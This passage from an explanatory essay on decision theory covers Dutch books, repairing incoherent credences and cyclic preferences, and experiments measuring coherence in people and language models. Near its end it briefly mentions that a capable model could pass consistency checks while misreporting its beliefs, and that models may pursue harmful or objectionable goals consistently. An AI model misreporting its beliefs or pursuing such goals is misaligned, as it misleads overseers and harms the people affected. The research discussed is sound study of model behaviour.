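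The sweetened bet shows that the bettor does not have a preference structure over every set of bets. She firmly prefers the sweetened bet to Bet 1, and she would choose Bet 1 over Bet 2. She should therefore be willing to choose the sweetened bet over Bet 2, but she isn't. If she follows the two steps anyway, she discards Bet 1 and then takes Bet 2 over the sweetened bet. She would have bet on rain if offered only Bets 1 and 2, but adding a slightly better bet on rain makes her bet against rain.

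## Can the beliefs or the preferences be repaired first?

The bettor could remove her cycle instead of looking for a rule for choosing despite it. If her credences were coherent, each bet would have the same expected utility on every partition, and she could take the best one. She could also keep her credences and turn her cyclic preferences into a ranking. Either way, she has to change something she now believes or prefers, and she can't tell from the inconsistency alone which belief or preference to change.

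### The nearest coherent credences

The bettor gives rain a credence of 0.6, but her credences in rain with wind and rain without wind add up to 0.4. She could settle the conflict by changing her credences as little as possible overall. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, list an agent's credences and look for the nearest coherent credences in the same propositions. If distance is measured by the sum of the squared changes, there is always exactly one nearest set, because if two coherent sets were equally near, the set halfway between them would also be coherent and would be nearer than either.

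Apart from her certainty that some kind of weather will occur, the bettor has eight credences: four in the kinds of weather, and one each in rain, no rain, wind and no wind. Let *r* be the repaired credence in rain. Her credences treat windy and still weather alike, so the repair divides *r* equally between the two rainy kinds and 1 − *r* equally between the two dry kinds. The changes to the four kinds then add (*r* − 0.4)² to the distance, and the changes to rain and no rain add (*r* − 0.6)² each. Her credences in wind and no wind stay at 0.5. The total is

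(*r* − 0.4)² + 2(*r* − 0.6)²,

which is smallest when *r* = (0.4 + 2 × 0.6)/3 = 8/15. Bets 1, 2 and 3 then score 1.33, 0.67 and 1, so she should take Bet 1.

Leaving her credence in no rain off the list changes the result, even though in any coherent set that credence is just 1 minus the credence in rain. The figure of 0.6 then counts once instead of twice, so *r* falls to 1/2 and all three bets score 1.

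The measure of distance matters too. Hess and Levine also consider the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a repaired credence *p* and an original credence *q* is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

It treats a change from 0.01 to 0.02 as much larger than one from 0.50 to 0.51. Here are the results for the bettor.

| Credences listed | Distance | Rain | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 |
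|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | squared | 0.53 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| All except no rain | squared | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All eight | Kullback–Leibler | 0.52 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| All except no rain | Kullback–Leibler | 0.49 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 1 |

In the last row, Bet 2 ranks first. When the credence in wind is 0.5, the ranking depends on whether the repaired credence in rain is above or below a half, and some of these repairs put it above while others put it below.

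Hess and Levine allow the agent to give more weight to credences that rest on more evidence. They also show that if each credence is the frequency of an event in a separate series of trials, the right measure swaps *p* and *q* in the formula and weights each term by the number of trials. The result is the coherent set under which the observed frequencies were most likely. For the bettor, swapping *p* and *q* without adding weights gives the same figures to two decimal places. But she has no record of trials behind her credences, so she can't use their result to choose a row.

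### What a repair guarantees

There is still a good argument for making some repair. Suppose a forecaster's penalty for each credence is the square of its distance from 1 if the proposition is true and from 0 if it is false. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report their real credences. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that under any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty whatever happens, and no coherent forecast has such an alternative. The paper credits Bruno de Finetti with beginning this line of work. Hess and Levine add that moving from an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent one reduces the penalty by at least the distance between them, if the measure of distance matches the scoring rule.

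Repairing the bettor's eight credences moves them a squared distance of about 0.027 and lowers her total penalty from 1.68 to 1.65 if it rains and from 1.88 to 1.85 if it doesn't. She also earned an extra 67p on average with these same repaired credences when a shop offered her tickets at random prices.

The distance can measure how incoherent an agent is. Hess and Levine suggest using it to look for beliefs in large language models, whose answers can change when someone rewords the question. Researchers would train several simple predictors, each estimating the model's credences in related statements from its internal state. If the estimates are close to coherent, the model might be said to have beliefs about those statements. If they are far from coherent, the model may have no such beliefs, or the predictors may have missed them.

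Another measure is the most that a bookmaker can be sure of winning for each pound of stakes. The bettor's Dutch book costs her £20 on three £100 tickets, or about 7p in the pound, and no other set of bets at her prices guarantees a larger loss per pound. If she moves halfway to the repaired credences, the same three trades cost her £10, and her penalty as a forecaster also falls whatever the weather. Julia Staffel's case for approximate coherence rests on gains of this kind, which matter because people will never be fully coherent.

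### Do repaired credences guide action well?

Konek objects that being hard to exploit is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be perfectly coherent, and so equally safe from Dutch books, but the forecaster's credences lead to better decisions.

Konek's main example is a man called Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. He has a credence of 0.2 in heads, which is right, and 0.2 in tails, which is far too low. Under squared distance, the nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose he has to choose between these options:

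| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option F | 3 | 4 |
| Option G | −1 | 6 |

Given the known chances, G has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 6 = 4.6, compared with 3.8 for F. Anyone whose credence in heads is below 1/3 will choose G. Joshua would therefore choose G, the better option, if he relied on his credence in heads, but F if he relied on his credence in tails. After the repair he would choose F either way.

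Since the known chances are 0.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails, the agent would do better to keep his credence in heads at 0.2 and raise his credence in tails towards 0.8 than to move both towards 0.5. Going halfway to the known chances protects him from Dutch books exactly as much as going halfway to 0.5 and 0.5, and it gives better expected results. Judged by the known chances, even credences of 0.2 and 0.794, which a bookmaker can still exploit, are a better guide than 0.5 and 0.5.

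Staffel recommends moving directly to the nearest coherent credences only for agents who have no information favouring another route. Joshua has such information, and the bettor might too. If her 0.6 for rain comes from a good weather forecast and her other figures are guesses, she should keep the 0.6 and raise both rainy kinds of weather to 0.3. Bet 1 then scores 2 and Bet 2 scores 0. If she has studied the four kinds of weather carefully but never thought much about rain in general, she should lower rain to 0.4, and then Bet 1 scores 0 and Bet 2 scores 2.

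Konek wants to keep Staffel's argument but measure guidance as Pettigrew did, by how well an agent's choices turn out on average over the decisions it might face. Staffel's argument requires a single small step that improves both accuracy and guidance, whereas Pettigrew's required only a coherent set of credences that does better. Konek shows that such a step exists only if the measures of accuracy and guidance are similar enough. For credences of 0.9 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation, there are two standard scoring rules for which no small step is sure to improve both accuracy and guidance. Konek doesn't defend the assumption that the measures are similar. The proof covers only one proposition and its negation, and choices between two options, so it doesn't yet apply to the bettor's eight credences and three bets.

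### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a circle

Suppose the bettor keeps her credences and tries to repair her preferences. In pairwise comparisons she prefers Bet 1 to Bet 2 by £2, Bet 2 to Bet 3 by £1, and Bet 3 to Bet 1 by £1. These margins add up to £4 around the loop, but they would add up to zero if each were the difference between two bets' scores. A bookmaker running a money pump can charge her up to that £4 each time she goes around the loop.

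*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) shows how to find the scores whose differences come closest to the margins, again by making the sum of squared errors as small as possible. This is called a Hodge decomposition, after the mathematician William Hodge. If the agent has compared every pair, an option's score is its average margin over everything on the menu, including a margin of 0 over itself:

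- Bet 1: (0 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1/3
- Bet 2: (−2 + 0 + 1)/3 = −1/3
- Bet 3: (1 − 1 + 0)/3 = 0

Ranked by score, Bet 1 comes first, then Bet 3, then Bet 2. The differences between the scores form the ranked part of her preferences, and the rest is the circular part.

| Comparison | Margin | Ranked part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 over Bet 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Bet 2 over Bet 3 | 1 | −1/3 | 4/3 |
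| Bet 3 over Bet 1 | 1 | −1/3 | 4/3 |

Singh and Davidov, in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, explain that there is only one way to make this split and that the ranked and circular parts are at right angles. The squares of the two parts therefore add up to the squares of the margins, which total 6. The ranked part's squares sum to 2/3, which is one ninth of that total, so Bet 1's first place rests on a small part of the bettor's preferences.

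Preferences can also have a circular part without containing a cycle. Suppose an agent's ranked part puts A above B by 1, B above C by 1, and A above C by 2. A circular part of size 1 raises the first two margins to 2 and lowers the third to 1, but the agent still prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. A cycle appears only when the circular part is larger than 2. An observer who records only which option the agent prefers, not by how much, would miss a smaller circular part.

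By coincidence, the Hodge scores differ by the same amounts as the bets' expected utilities after the first repair of her credences, which were 1.33, 0.67 and 1. Repairing all eight credences gives her view of rain alone twice the weight of her view of the four kinds of weather, and a Hodge decomposition does the same when there are three bets. But the Hodge scores depend on which options we list. If the menu has a second free ticket just like Bet 3, every bet gets a Hodge score of 0, and with a third such ticket, Bet 2 comes first. Extra tickets don't affect the repair of her credences, which depends on which beliefs we list.

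A Hodge decomposition can overturn preferences that were already consistent. Suppose someone prefers A to B by 10p, A to C by 10p, and B to C by £10. These preferences have no cycle and rank A first, but the decomposition gives B the highest score because of its large margin over C.

### Reversing as few preferences as possible

We could avoid that problem by ignoring the margins and choosing the ranking that reverses the fewest preferences. This never changes a ranking that is already consistent. But the bettor's cycle has three such rankings, 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, because reversing any one of her preferences removes the cycle. Each bet comes first in one of them. The Hodge ranking, 1-3-2, is not among them because it reverses two of her three preferences.

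The pseudonymous writer niplav compares the two methods in an essay on making preferences consistent. Finding a ranking with the fewest reversals, known as Slater's problem, is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. A computer can find Hodge scores quickly, in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of options. Minimal reversal better preserves sensible parts of the original preferences. For example, if an agent prefers every option in one group to every option outside it, minimal reversal always preserves this. niplav conjectures that Hodge scores do too when all margins are the same size, and has checked this for every pattern of preferences among up to five options.

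We might hope to preserve more, such as every set of preferences that is consistent by itself. One ranking can't do this for the bettor, because each of her three preferences is consistent alone but no ranking includes them all. A list of rankings could cover every such set, but niplav proves that the list would have to be impractically long. Suppose an agent's preferences form *n* separate three-way cycles, stacked so that she prefers everything in a higher cycle to everything in a lower one. Picking one preference from each cycle gives a consistent set, and there are 3ⁿ ways to pick. A ranking can respect at most two of the three preferences in each cycle, so it covers at most 2ⁿ of these sets. The list therefore needs at least 1.5ⁿ rankings, which is more than 3,300 for 20 cycles.

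### The transitive core

A more cautious repair keeps the preferences that cause no trouble and gives up the rest. In Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, the test uses one other option at a time. An agent's weak preference for *x* over *y* belongs to the transitive core if, for every option *z*,

- whenever the agent weakly prefers *z* to *x*, it also weakly prefers *z* to *y*
- whenever the agent weakly prefers *y* to *z*, it also weakly prefers *x* to *z*.

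None of the bettor's preferences among the three original bets passes the test. Her preference for Bet 1 over Bet 2, for example, fails because she prefers Bet 3 to Bet 1 but not to Bet 2. If we add Bet 4, which always pays 10p less than Bet 1, her preference for Bet 1 over Bet 4 is the only one that passes.

Deleting every preference that belongs to a cycle would have removed this one too, because she prefers Bet 1 to Bet 4, Bet 4 to Bet 2, Bet 2 to Bet 3, and Bet 3 to Bet 1. In a larger example from Nishimura, someone ranks ten wines consistently, except that they choose the worst over the best. Every preference then belongs to a cycle, so deletion would remove them all. The transitive core keeps their ranking of the middle eight wines and leaves the best and worst unranked.

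The core can also include preferences that an agent cannot express directly. The bather who notices only differences of at least 3°C is indifferent between baths at 19°C and 21°C, but she prefers the 21°C bath, and not the 19°C bath, to one at 17°C. The core therefore ranks 21°C above 19°C and, by similar reasoning, 19°C above 17°C.

Nishimura proves that this is the only method that satisfies six conditions. One condition is that it must never attribute to an agent a preference that the agent's choices don't show. Another is that it must keep every preference that belongs to no cycle. If it accepts a preference based on a large set of observations, it must also accept that preference based on a smaller set, which contains fewer conflicts. *The Rational Core of Preference Relations* (Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok, 2018) makes a related proposal for choices between lotteries. It also requires the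 surviving preferences to satisfy the independence axiom, under which mixing the same third lottery into two others never changes which of them the agent prefers.

The transitive core is so cautious that it leaves the bettor with no preferences among the three original bets, so all three are maximal. It can also discard a preference she should obviously keep. The sweetened version of Bet 1 always pays more than Bet 1, but the two form a three-way cycle with Bet 2, so on that menu the core drops her preference for the sweetened bet over Bet 1.

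### Is there a rational agent to recover?

Nishimura assumes that the agent has a complete and transitive "true" preference that mistakes have distorted. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise this assumption, which they find throughout behavioural welfare economics. They call the attempt to recover true preferences "preference purification". They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

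In one experiment, students who received a coffee mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. The difference seems unreasonable, but it doesn't show which figure is too high or too low, or that either group had a true valuation somewhere in between.

Infante and colleagues' main argument is about a man called Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. To find his true preference, we are supposed to ask what he would choose without any limits on his attention, information, reasoning or self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has none of these limits but has the same feelings as Joe. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. He too feels drawn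 to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he follows that feeling. If we insist that a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and it would not be evidence of what Joe wanted all along.

This objection applies to the bettor's repaired preferences if we present them as what she really wants. The Hodge scores rank Bet 1 first on one menu but Bet 2 first when we add copies of Bet 3, and it is hard to believe that copying a ticket changed her true preference between the other two bets. Infante and colleagues do not object to a more modest use of the same methods, which they call regularisation. An economist who models unemployment may have to assign a single home address to people who have two or none. The assignment is partly arbitrary, but it makes the data usable, and nobody claims to have discovered where these people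 truly live. A financial adviser could likewise use Hodge scores to get a workable ranking of the bets, without claiming that it shows what the bettor really wants.

### Repairing only the beliefs

People who repair beliefs and leave tastes alone have a reply, because beliefs can be checked against the world in a way that tastes can't. Köszegi and Rabin, for instance, called a belief about coin flips mistaken because it disagreed with how often the coin lands heads. Infante and colleagues concede a similar point. They think it reasonable to say that a customer has made a mistake if several energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs and the customer picks a more expensive one. This judgement doesn't depend on a rational agent hidden inside the customer, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price.

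The bettor's case is similar. She wants more money whatever the weather, and given the range of decisions described earlier, she would earn more on average in every kind of weather with the repaired credences. We can recommend them without claiming that she already believed the chance of rain was 8/15. That figure depends on the list of credences and the measure of distance, and many other coherent sets would also have been better for her than her own. To choose among them, she needs evidence about rain. If it has rained on 40% of similar days, she should lower her credence to 0.4 and take Bet 2, even though the nearest coherent credences favoured Bet 1.

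The reply works only if the agent really has the mistaken beliefs. Infante and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Allais paradox, a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

1. The first choice is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
2. The second is between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

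Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second. No utility function for money fits both choices if people maximise expected utility. Some economists explain these choices by supposing that people give the 1% chance of nothing too much weight, and then correct the weight to find out what people would have chosen. But the experimenter has told everyone the probabilities, and if asked how likely the 1% outcome was, people would presumably say 1%. They choose *as if* they had a false belief, but they don't actually hold it, so correcting the weight is another way of purifying their preferences.

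Repairing beliefs also can't remove a preference cycle that inconsistent beliefs didn't cause. The gambler who always backs whichever of two horses is more likely to finish ahead has cyclic preferences despite having coherent credences.

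## How often do people and AI systems choose in this way?

Most people in laboratory experiments make some choices that no single ranking of the options explains, although steady cycles like the bettor's are rare. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, often produce probabilities that contradict one another, and their choices can change when the options are reordered. Few studies of people or language models can show whether inconsistent beliefs caused the inconsistent choices.

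### Measuring inconsistency

One careless purchase can violate GARP, the condition that rules out cycles in a shopper's purchases, so economists also measure how serious a violation is. Sydney Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, from 1973, measures how far the shopper's budgets must shrink before the cycle disappears. The shopper in the earlier example had 2 coins a day and bought rice on Monday, beans on Tuesday and lentils on Wednesday. Each day, the food that completed the cycle cost 1 coin. If we count only the goods that cost less than half of what the shopper spent, no preferences are left to form a cycle, so the index is 0.5. A shopper who satisfies GARP scores 1.

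People often take an index score of 0.95 to mean that a shopper wastes 5% of the budget, though the economist Federico Echenique has questioned such interpretations. *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation* (Dziewulski, 2021) relates the index to agents who accept any option whose utility is close to the highest available.

The money pump index measures how much a trader could earn from the cycle. A trader can buy beans for 1 coin on Monday and sell them to the shopper for 2 on Tuesday, then do the same with lentils the next day and with rice the following Monday. The trader earns 3 of the 6 coins the shopper spends, so this index is also 0.5. The two indices differ when some links in a cycle are weaker than others. If beans had cost 1.8 coins on Monday, shrinking the budgets by a tenth would break the cycle, so the efficiency index would be 0.9.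 The trader would still earn 2.2 of the 6 coins, so the money pump index would be about 0.37.

Andrews explains that each index has a flaw. The efficiency index can equal 1 despite a violation if one bundle costs exactly as much as another, though Andrews proves that drawing prices at random almost surely avoids this. The money pump index can jump after a tiny change in what the shopper buys.

For credences, the corresponding measure is a bookmaker's largest guaranteed profit per pound of stakes, which for the bettor is 1/15 of a pound, or about 7p. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows that this figure is also the agent's distance from coherence. The agent can become coherent without changing any credence by more than this amount, but no smaller limit would be enough. For example, changing each of the bettor's three credences about rain by 1/15 gives her repaired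 credences of 8/15, 4/15 and 4/15.

### Testing beliefs and tastes together

An agent could have coherent credences and orderly tastes but fail to combine them. In 2015 Echenique and Kota Saito found a test for this, called the strong axiom of revealed subjective expected utility. It applies to people who buy tickets, at known prices, that pay out in different states of the world. For example, one ticket might pay £1 if it rains on a certain date, and another might pay £1 if it stays dry.

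| Day of purchase | Rain ticket | Dry ticket | Tickets bought | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60p | 40p | 6 rain, 1 dry | £4.00 |
| Second | 40p | 60p | 3 rain, 2 dry | £2.40 |

These purchases satisfy GARP. The buyer could have afforded the second set of tickets on the first day, but the first set would have cost £3 on the second day. So some utility function over the two kinds of ticket fits the purchases, but no expected utility maximiser who dislikes risk would make them.

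To see why, write *u*′(*x*) for the value of a little more money to someone who will receive £*x*, and *c* for the buyer's credences. An expected utility maximiser adjusts the purchases until these values are in proportion to the prices:

- First day: *c*(rain) *u*′(6) / (*c*(dry) *u*′(1)) = 60/40
- Second day: *c*(rain) *u*′(3) / (*c*(dry) *u*′(2)) = 40/60

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the credences and leaves

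(*u*′(6)/*u*′(3)) × (*u*′(2)/*u*′(1)) = 9/4.

For someone who dislikes risk, extra money is never worth more at a higher payout, so neither fraction can exceed 1 and their product cannot be 9/4.

The general axiom applies the same reasoning to longer lists. We list pairs of payouts in which the first is larger than the second, so that every state and every day appears as often among the first payouts as among the second. Then we divide the ticket price for each first payout by the price for the second and multiply the results. The product must not exceed 1. Echenique and Saito proved that purchases pass this test exactly when one set of credences and one concave utility function for money explain them all.

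A buyer who fails the test might have thought rain more likely on the first day, or valued money in wet weather more that day, and the test can't show which. In 2023 Echenique, Saito and Taisuke Imai measured how much an agent's beliefs would have to vary between purchases to explain a failure. They proved that the required variation is the same if the prices, or the value of money in each state, vary instead of the beliefs.

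### Seventy-five decisions

In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) studied 308 people in Britain and Germany. Each person saw 15 menus of two to four lotteries five times, without feedback. One lottery, for example, had a 10% chance of nothing, a 60% chance of €10 and a 30% chance of €20. People could also postpone a choice, which cost them 50 cents if the experimenters later picked that decision for payment.

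Only 11% of subjects made all 75 decisions in line with one strict ranking. But someone who picks different lotteries from the same menu on different occasions might be indifferent between them. When Dohmen and Gerasimou allowed for this, the share rose to 26%, and 17% of subjects also satisfied their tests of expected utility. This allowance is generous, but some changes of choice still count as inconsistent, because indifference between lotteries on one menu has to fit the subject's choices from the other menus.

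People became more consistent with practice. In the first round of 15 decisions, 34% of subjects made choices that fitted a strict ranking, compared with 57.5% in the last. The share who violated transitivity at least once in a round fell from 25% to 12%, and the share who violated contraction consistency fell from 62% to 33%. No subject had a cycle of three strict preferences that held in all five rounds.

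Some apparent inconsistency may come from gaps in people's preferences. Twenty subjects postponed their choice every time they saw a particular pair of lotteries, which had awkward probabilities and the same low average payoff. In every round, about 15% of subjects postponed at least one choice, so practice did not help them decide.

*Categorize Then Choose* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) also reports an experiment in which cycles explained less of the inconsistency than menu effects. Subjects chose from every menu that could be formed from four schedules of payments over time, and most violated the weak axiom. Any such violation involves a cycle among pairs or a menu effect, in which someone prefers an option to each of the others in pairs but rejects it when all are available. The bettor showed a menu effect when an overpriced ticket on wind made her switch from Bet 1 to Bet 2. More than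 15% of the subjects' pairwise choices were cyclical, but menu effects accounted for most of the violations, so an observer who tests only pairs will miss much of the inconsistency.

### When splitting an event changes its probability

The experimenters told subjects the probabilities in the first study and the payments in the second, so false or shifting beliefs about the world probably did not cause these violations. Other experiments measure beliefs directly. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a death had a natural cause. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average estimates added up to 73%.

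Trading for money doesn't remove this effect. In 2013 Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer, Craig Fox and Thomas Langer described prediction markets in which traders bought and sold tickets on future events, including some in basketball and World Cup football. Splitting a range of results into several tickets raised the total price of that range. The researchers found similar patterns in existing markets for horse races and economic statistics.

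These designs come closest to tracing inconsistency to beliefs. If experimenters randomly assign people to see the split version of an event, the two groups should have similar tastes on average, so a difference in their probabilities or prices must come from the description. But the designs don't show how often the same people go on to make cyclic choices. To find that out, an experiment would have to measure each person's beliefs and choices on every menu.

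### Probabilities stated by language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times in separate conversations, so that its earlier answers don't affect later ones. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for probabilities of related future events. In 30 sets of questions, they checked whether the probabilities added up correctly, whether the models gave a broader event at least as high a probability as a narrower one, and whether they gave the same event the same probability when it was described differently.

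When each question went to a separate conversation, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every model and type of check. When a model answered a whole set in one conversation, the share of sets that allowed one fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4. The models could apply the rules of probability when the conversation included their earlier answers. This pattern resembles Elga and Rayo's access table, in which credences are coherent within each situation but not across them.

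Andrews and Sarkar measured the size of Dutch books, which a count does not show, for 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, using forecasts of share prices. They divided a share's possible next-day return into four ranges and asked, in separate conversations, about each of the 14 events made up of one, two or three ranges. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model averaged 0.2p per pound of stakes for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20p for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B dates from August 2025, so on this test the newer models were less coherent than an older one. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but the models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence.

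Further tests on GPT-OSS-120B show how easily a description can affect its answers:

- Asking about all 14 events at once almost eliminated the incoherence.
- Adding questions that linked two shares, or two days, increased it.
- Notes from the user about a phone battery at 70%, or a cup of coffee that morning, also increased it. A note giving the user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% was among the most disruptive and could reasonably count as evidence, but it should not have made the answers contradict one another.

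Random variation was not the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

Models make some familiar errors less often than people do. In the English-language tests in *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated a combination of two events as more probable than one of them, the mistake that most people made about Linda. Mistral Large did so 10% of the time. Andrews describes a harder test from 2025, in which Daniel Paleka and colleagues checked whether models' forecasts of events, their negations and their combinations were consistent. They found substantial inconsistencies even in models that reason at length before answering, and more consistent models made more accurate forecasts.

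### Choices made by language models

Coherent probabilities don't guarantee orderly choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked five models to choose between moral principles in short stories. The researchers varied the seriousness of the situations and the order of presentation, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model. A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets, but the models chose decisively, picking the same principle in each pair at least nine times out of ten, in only 8. GPT-5.2 did best, with a ranking that fitted 10 of its 12 sets.

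Models choose more consistently between investments. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave 12 models menus of assets with stated average returns and levels of risk. For models whose internal workings were public, they used the score the model computed for each answer to measure how strongly it preferred one asset to another. The models had almost perfectly transitive preferences and rejected assets with lower returns and higher risk.

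However, moving an asset to a different place on the menu could change its score, and so could adding a third asset that was clearly worse than one of the first two. These changes usually affected only the strength of a preference, so they altered the choice only when a model was close to indifferent. As in Manzini and Mariotti's experiment on people, menu effects were a bigger source of inconsistency than cycles. The investors' instructions stated all the relevant figures, so beliefs about the assets are again unlikely to explain the inconsistency.

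In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of AI models on the conditions for expected utility, including transitivity and the independence axiom. They found that models met these conditions more often when they could write out their reasoning first. When Qwen3, a small model they studied in detail, reasoned first, it chose gambles almost exactly by their average payoff. But it nearly always preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. Schmeidler designed his theory to explain this preference, which an agent with a single set of coherent credences should not have in general.

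An early study suggested that models were already very consistent. In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend in four areas: risky investments, payments over time, gifts to others, and food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people's scores in similar experiments. But each budget covered only two goods, so the experiment could not have found a cycle like the one with rice, beans and lentils, in which no two purchases conflict.

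Later results are more mixed. Andrews reports that in a 2025 experiment, asking a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made it violate GARP much more often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. In August 2026 Andrews knew of no study that had applied Echenique and Saito's test to a language model, although that test best fits agents that act on uncertain beliefs.

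### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

If a model's stated probabilities guided its choices, an observer could ask for them and work out its preferences. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using four medical tasks. They gave each model a patient's details and asked for the probability of an illness. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or decline to decide. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

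Their first check doesn't require knowing how a model values each outcome. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it only in the first group, and the first group turns out to be ill more often. The model must have used information in its diagnoses that its stated probabilities left out. All 16 combinations of model and task showed some sign of this, though the extra information was usually small. Knowing the model's action as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 15% on average for Llama, and by 5% or 6% for the other models.

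A second check is whether a model shifts towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill as its stated probability of illness rises. The models clearly passed in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly failed in one. The results for the rest were inconclusive. Stated probabilities are therefore a useful but imperfect guide to what these models will do. Passing both checks would show only that a model behaves like some agent that holds the stated beliefs, and a sufficiently capable model could pass while misreporting its beliefs.

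Yamin and colleagues also looked for the bettor's mistake. They compared a model's overall probability of illness with the average of its probabilities under each possible answer to a further question, such as whether the patient had a symptom, weighted by the probability it gave each answer. The two figures often differed. The models that acted most consistently on their probabilities were not always the most coherent, so an agent can act on its beliefs even when they contradict one another.

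Incoherence matters for a decision only if removing it would change what the agent does. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) call an agent "action coherent" if removing its incoherence would not change its actions. They studied statistical models, not language models, that choose which data to collect next. Several standard formulas for making this choice agree when a model is coherent, much as different formulas for expected utility do. With every approximate model they tried, the formulas often selected different data. The harm from these disagreements depended mainly on how accurate the model was.

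### Training for coherence

Training is one source of incoherence in language models. A model first learns to predict text by many authors, who disagree with one another. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows why even perfect prediction can produce inconsistent credences. Suppose half of the authors assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it write formally 80% of the time, and those who deny it write informally 80% of the time. A perfect predictor will then give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. A bookmaker could sell it a £1 ticket on the claim for 80p in formal language, buy it back for 20p in informal language, and keep 60p whether or not the claim is true.

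The style of a text is evidence about its author, so the predictor has made no mistake about the text. But asking about a claim formally does not make it more likely to be true. Training on more text of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the training does not penalise different answers to the same question.

Dragonevskiy added such a penalty, based on the profit a bookmaker could make, while training small models. The penalty cut the profit from bets on a claim and its negation to about a hundredth of its former level. However, half of the training runs produced models that gave uninformative answers, which are easy to keep consistent. Rewarding accuracy as well prevented this. A larger model became almost perfectly coherent but also nearly certain about most questions, so some of the improvement was overconfidence.

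Andrews proposes using the indices of violation more widely, both to evaluate models and to train them. A developer would generate bets, budgets and sets of tickets, record a model's responses, and penalise it for the size of the best Dutch book against it or for how far its efficiency index falls below 1. Andrews constructs a similar index for Echenique and Saito's axiom by ignoring small differences between payouts until the violation disappears. The developer doesn't need to know which events will happen or which purchases are best, because the tests compare the model's responses only with one another. Rewording the problems would let the developer also penalise preferences that depend on the description. Each test captures everything that its theory implies about the data, so a model that passes must fit some set of credences, some utility function, or both.

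Expected utility theory does not determine an agent's credences or utility function. A forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent, and would incur no penalty for incoherence. Buchanan and Foster trained one model to adopt several different attitudes to risk, and it matched each target closely. The same kind of training could presumably make a model pursue a harmful goal just as consistently. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in which larger models mostly satisfied the conditions for expected utility but sometimes had objectionable goals. A later study found that models' values were still substantially incoherent, so it is unclear how far such goals guide what models do.
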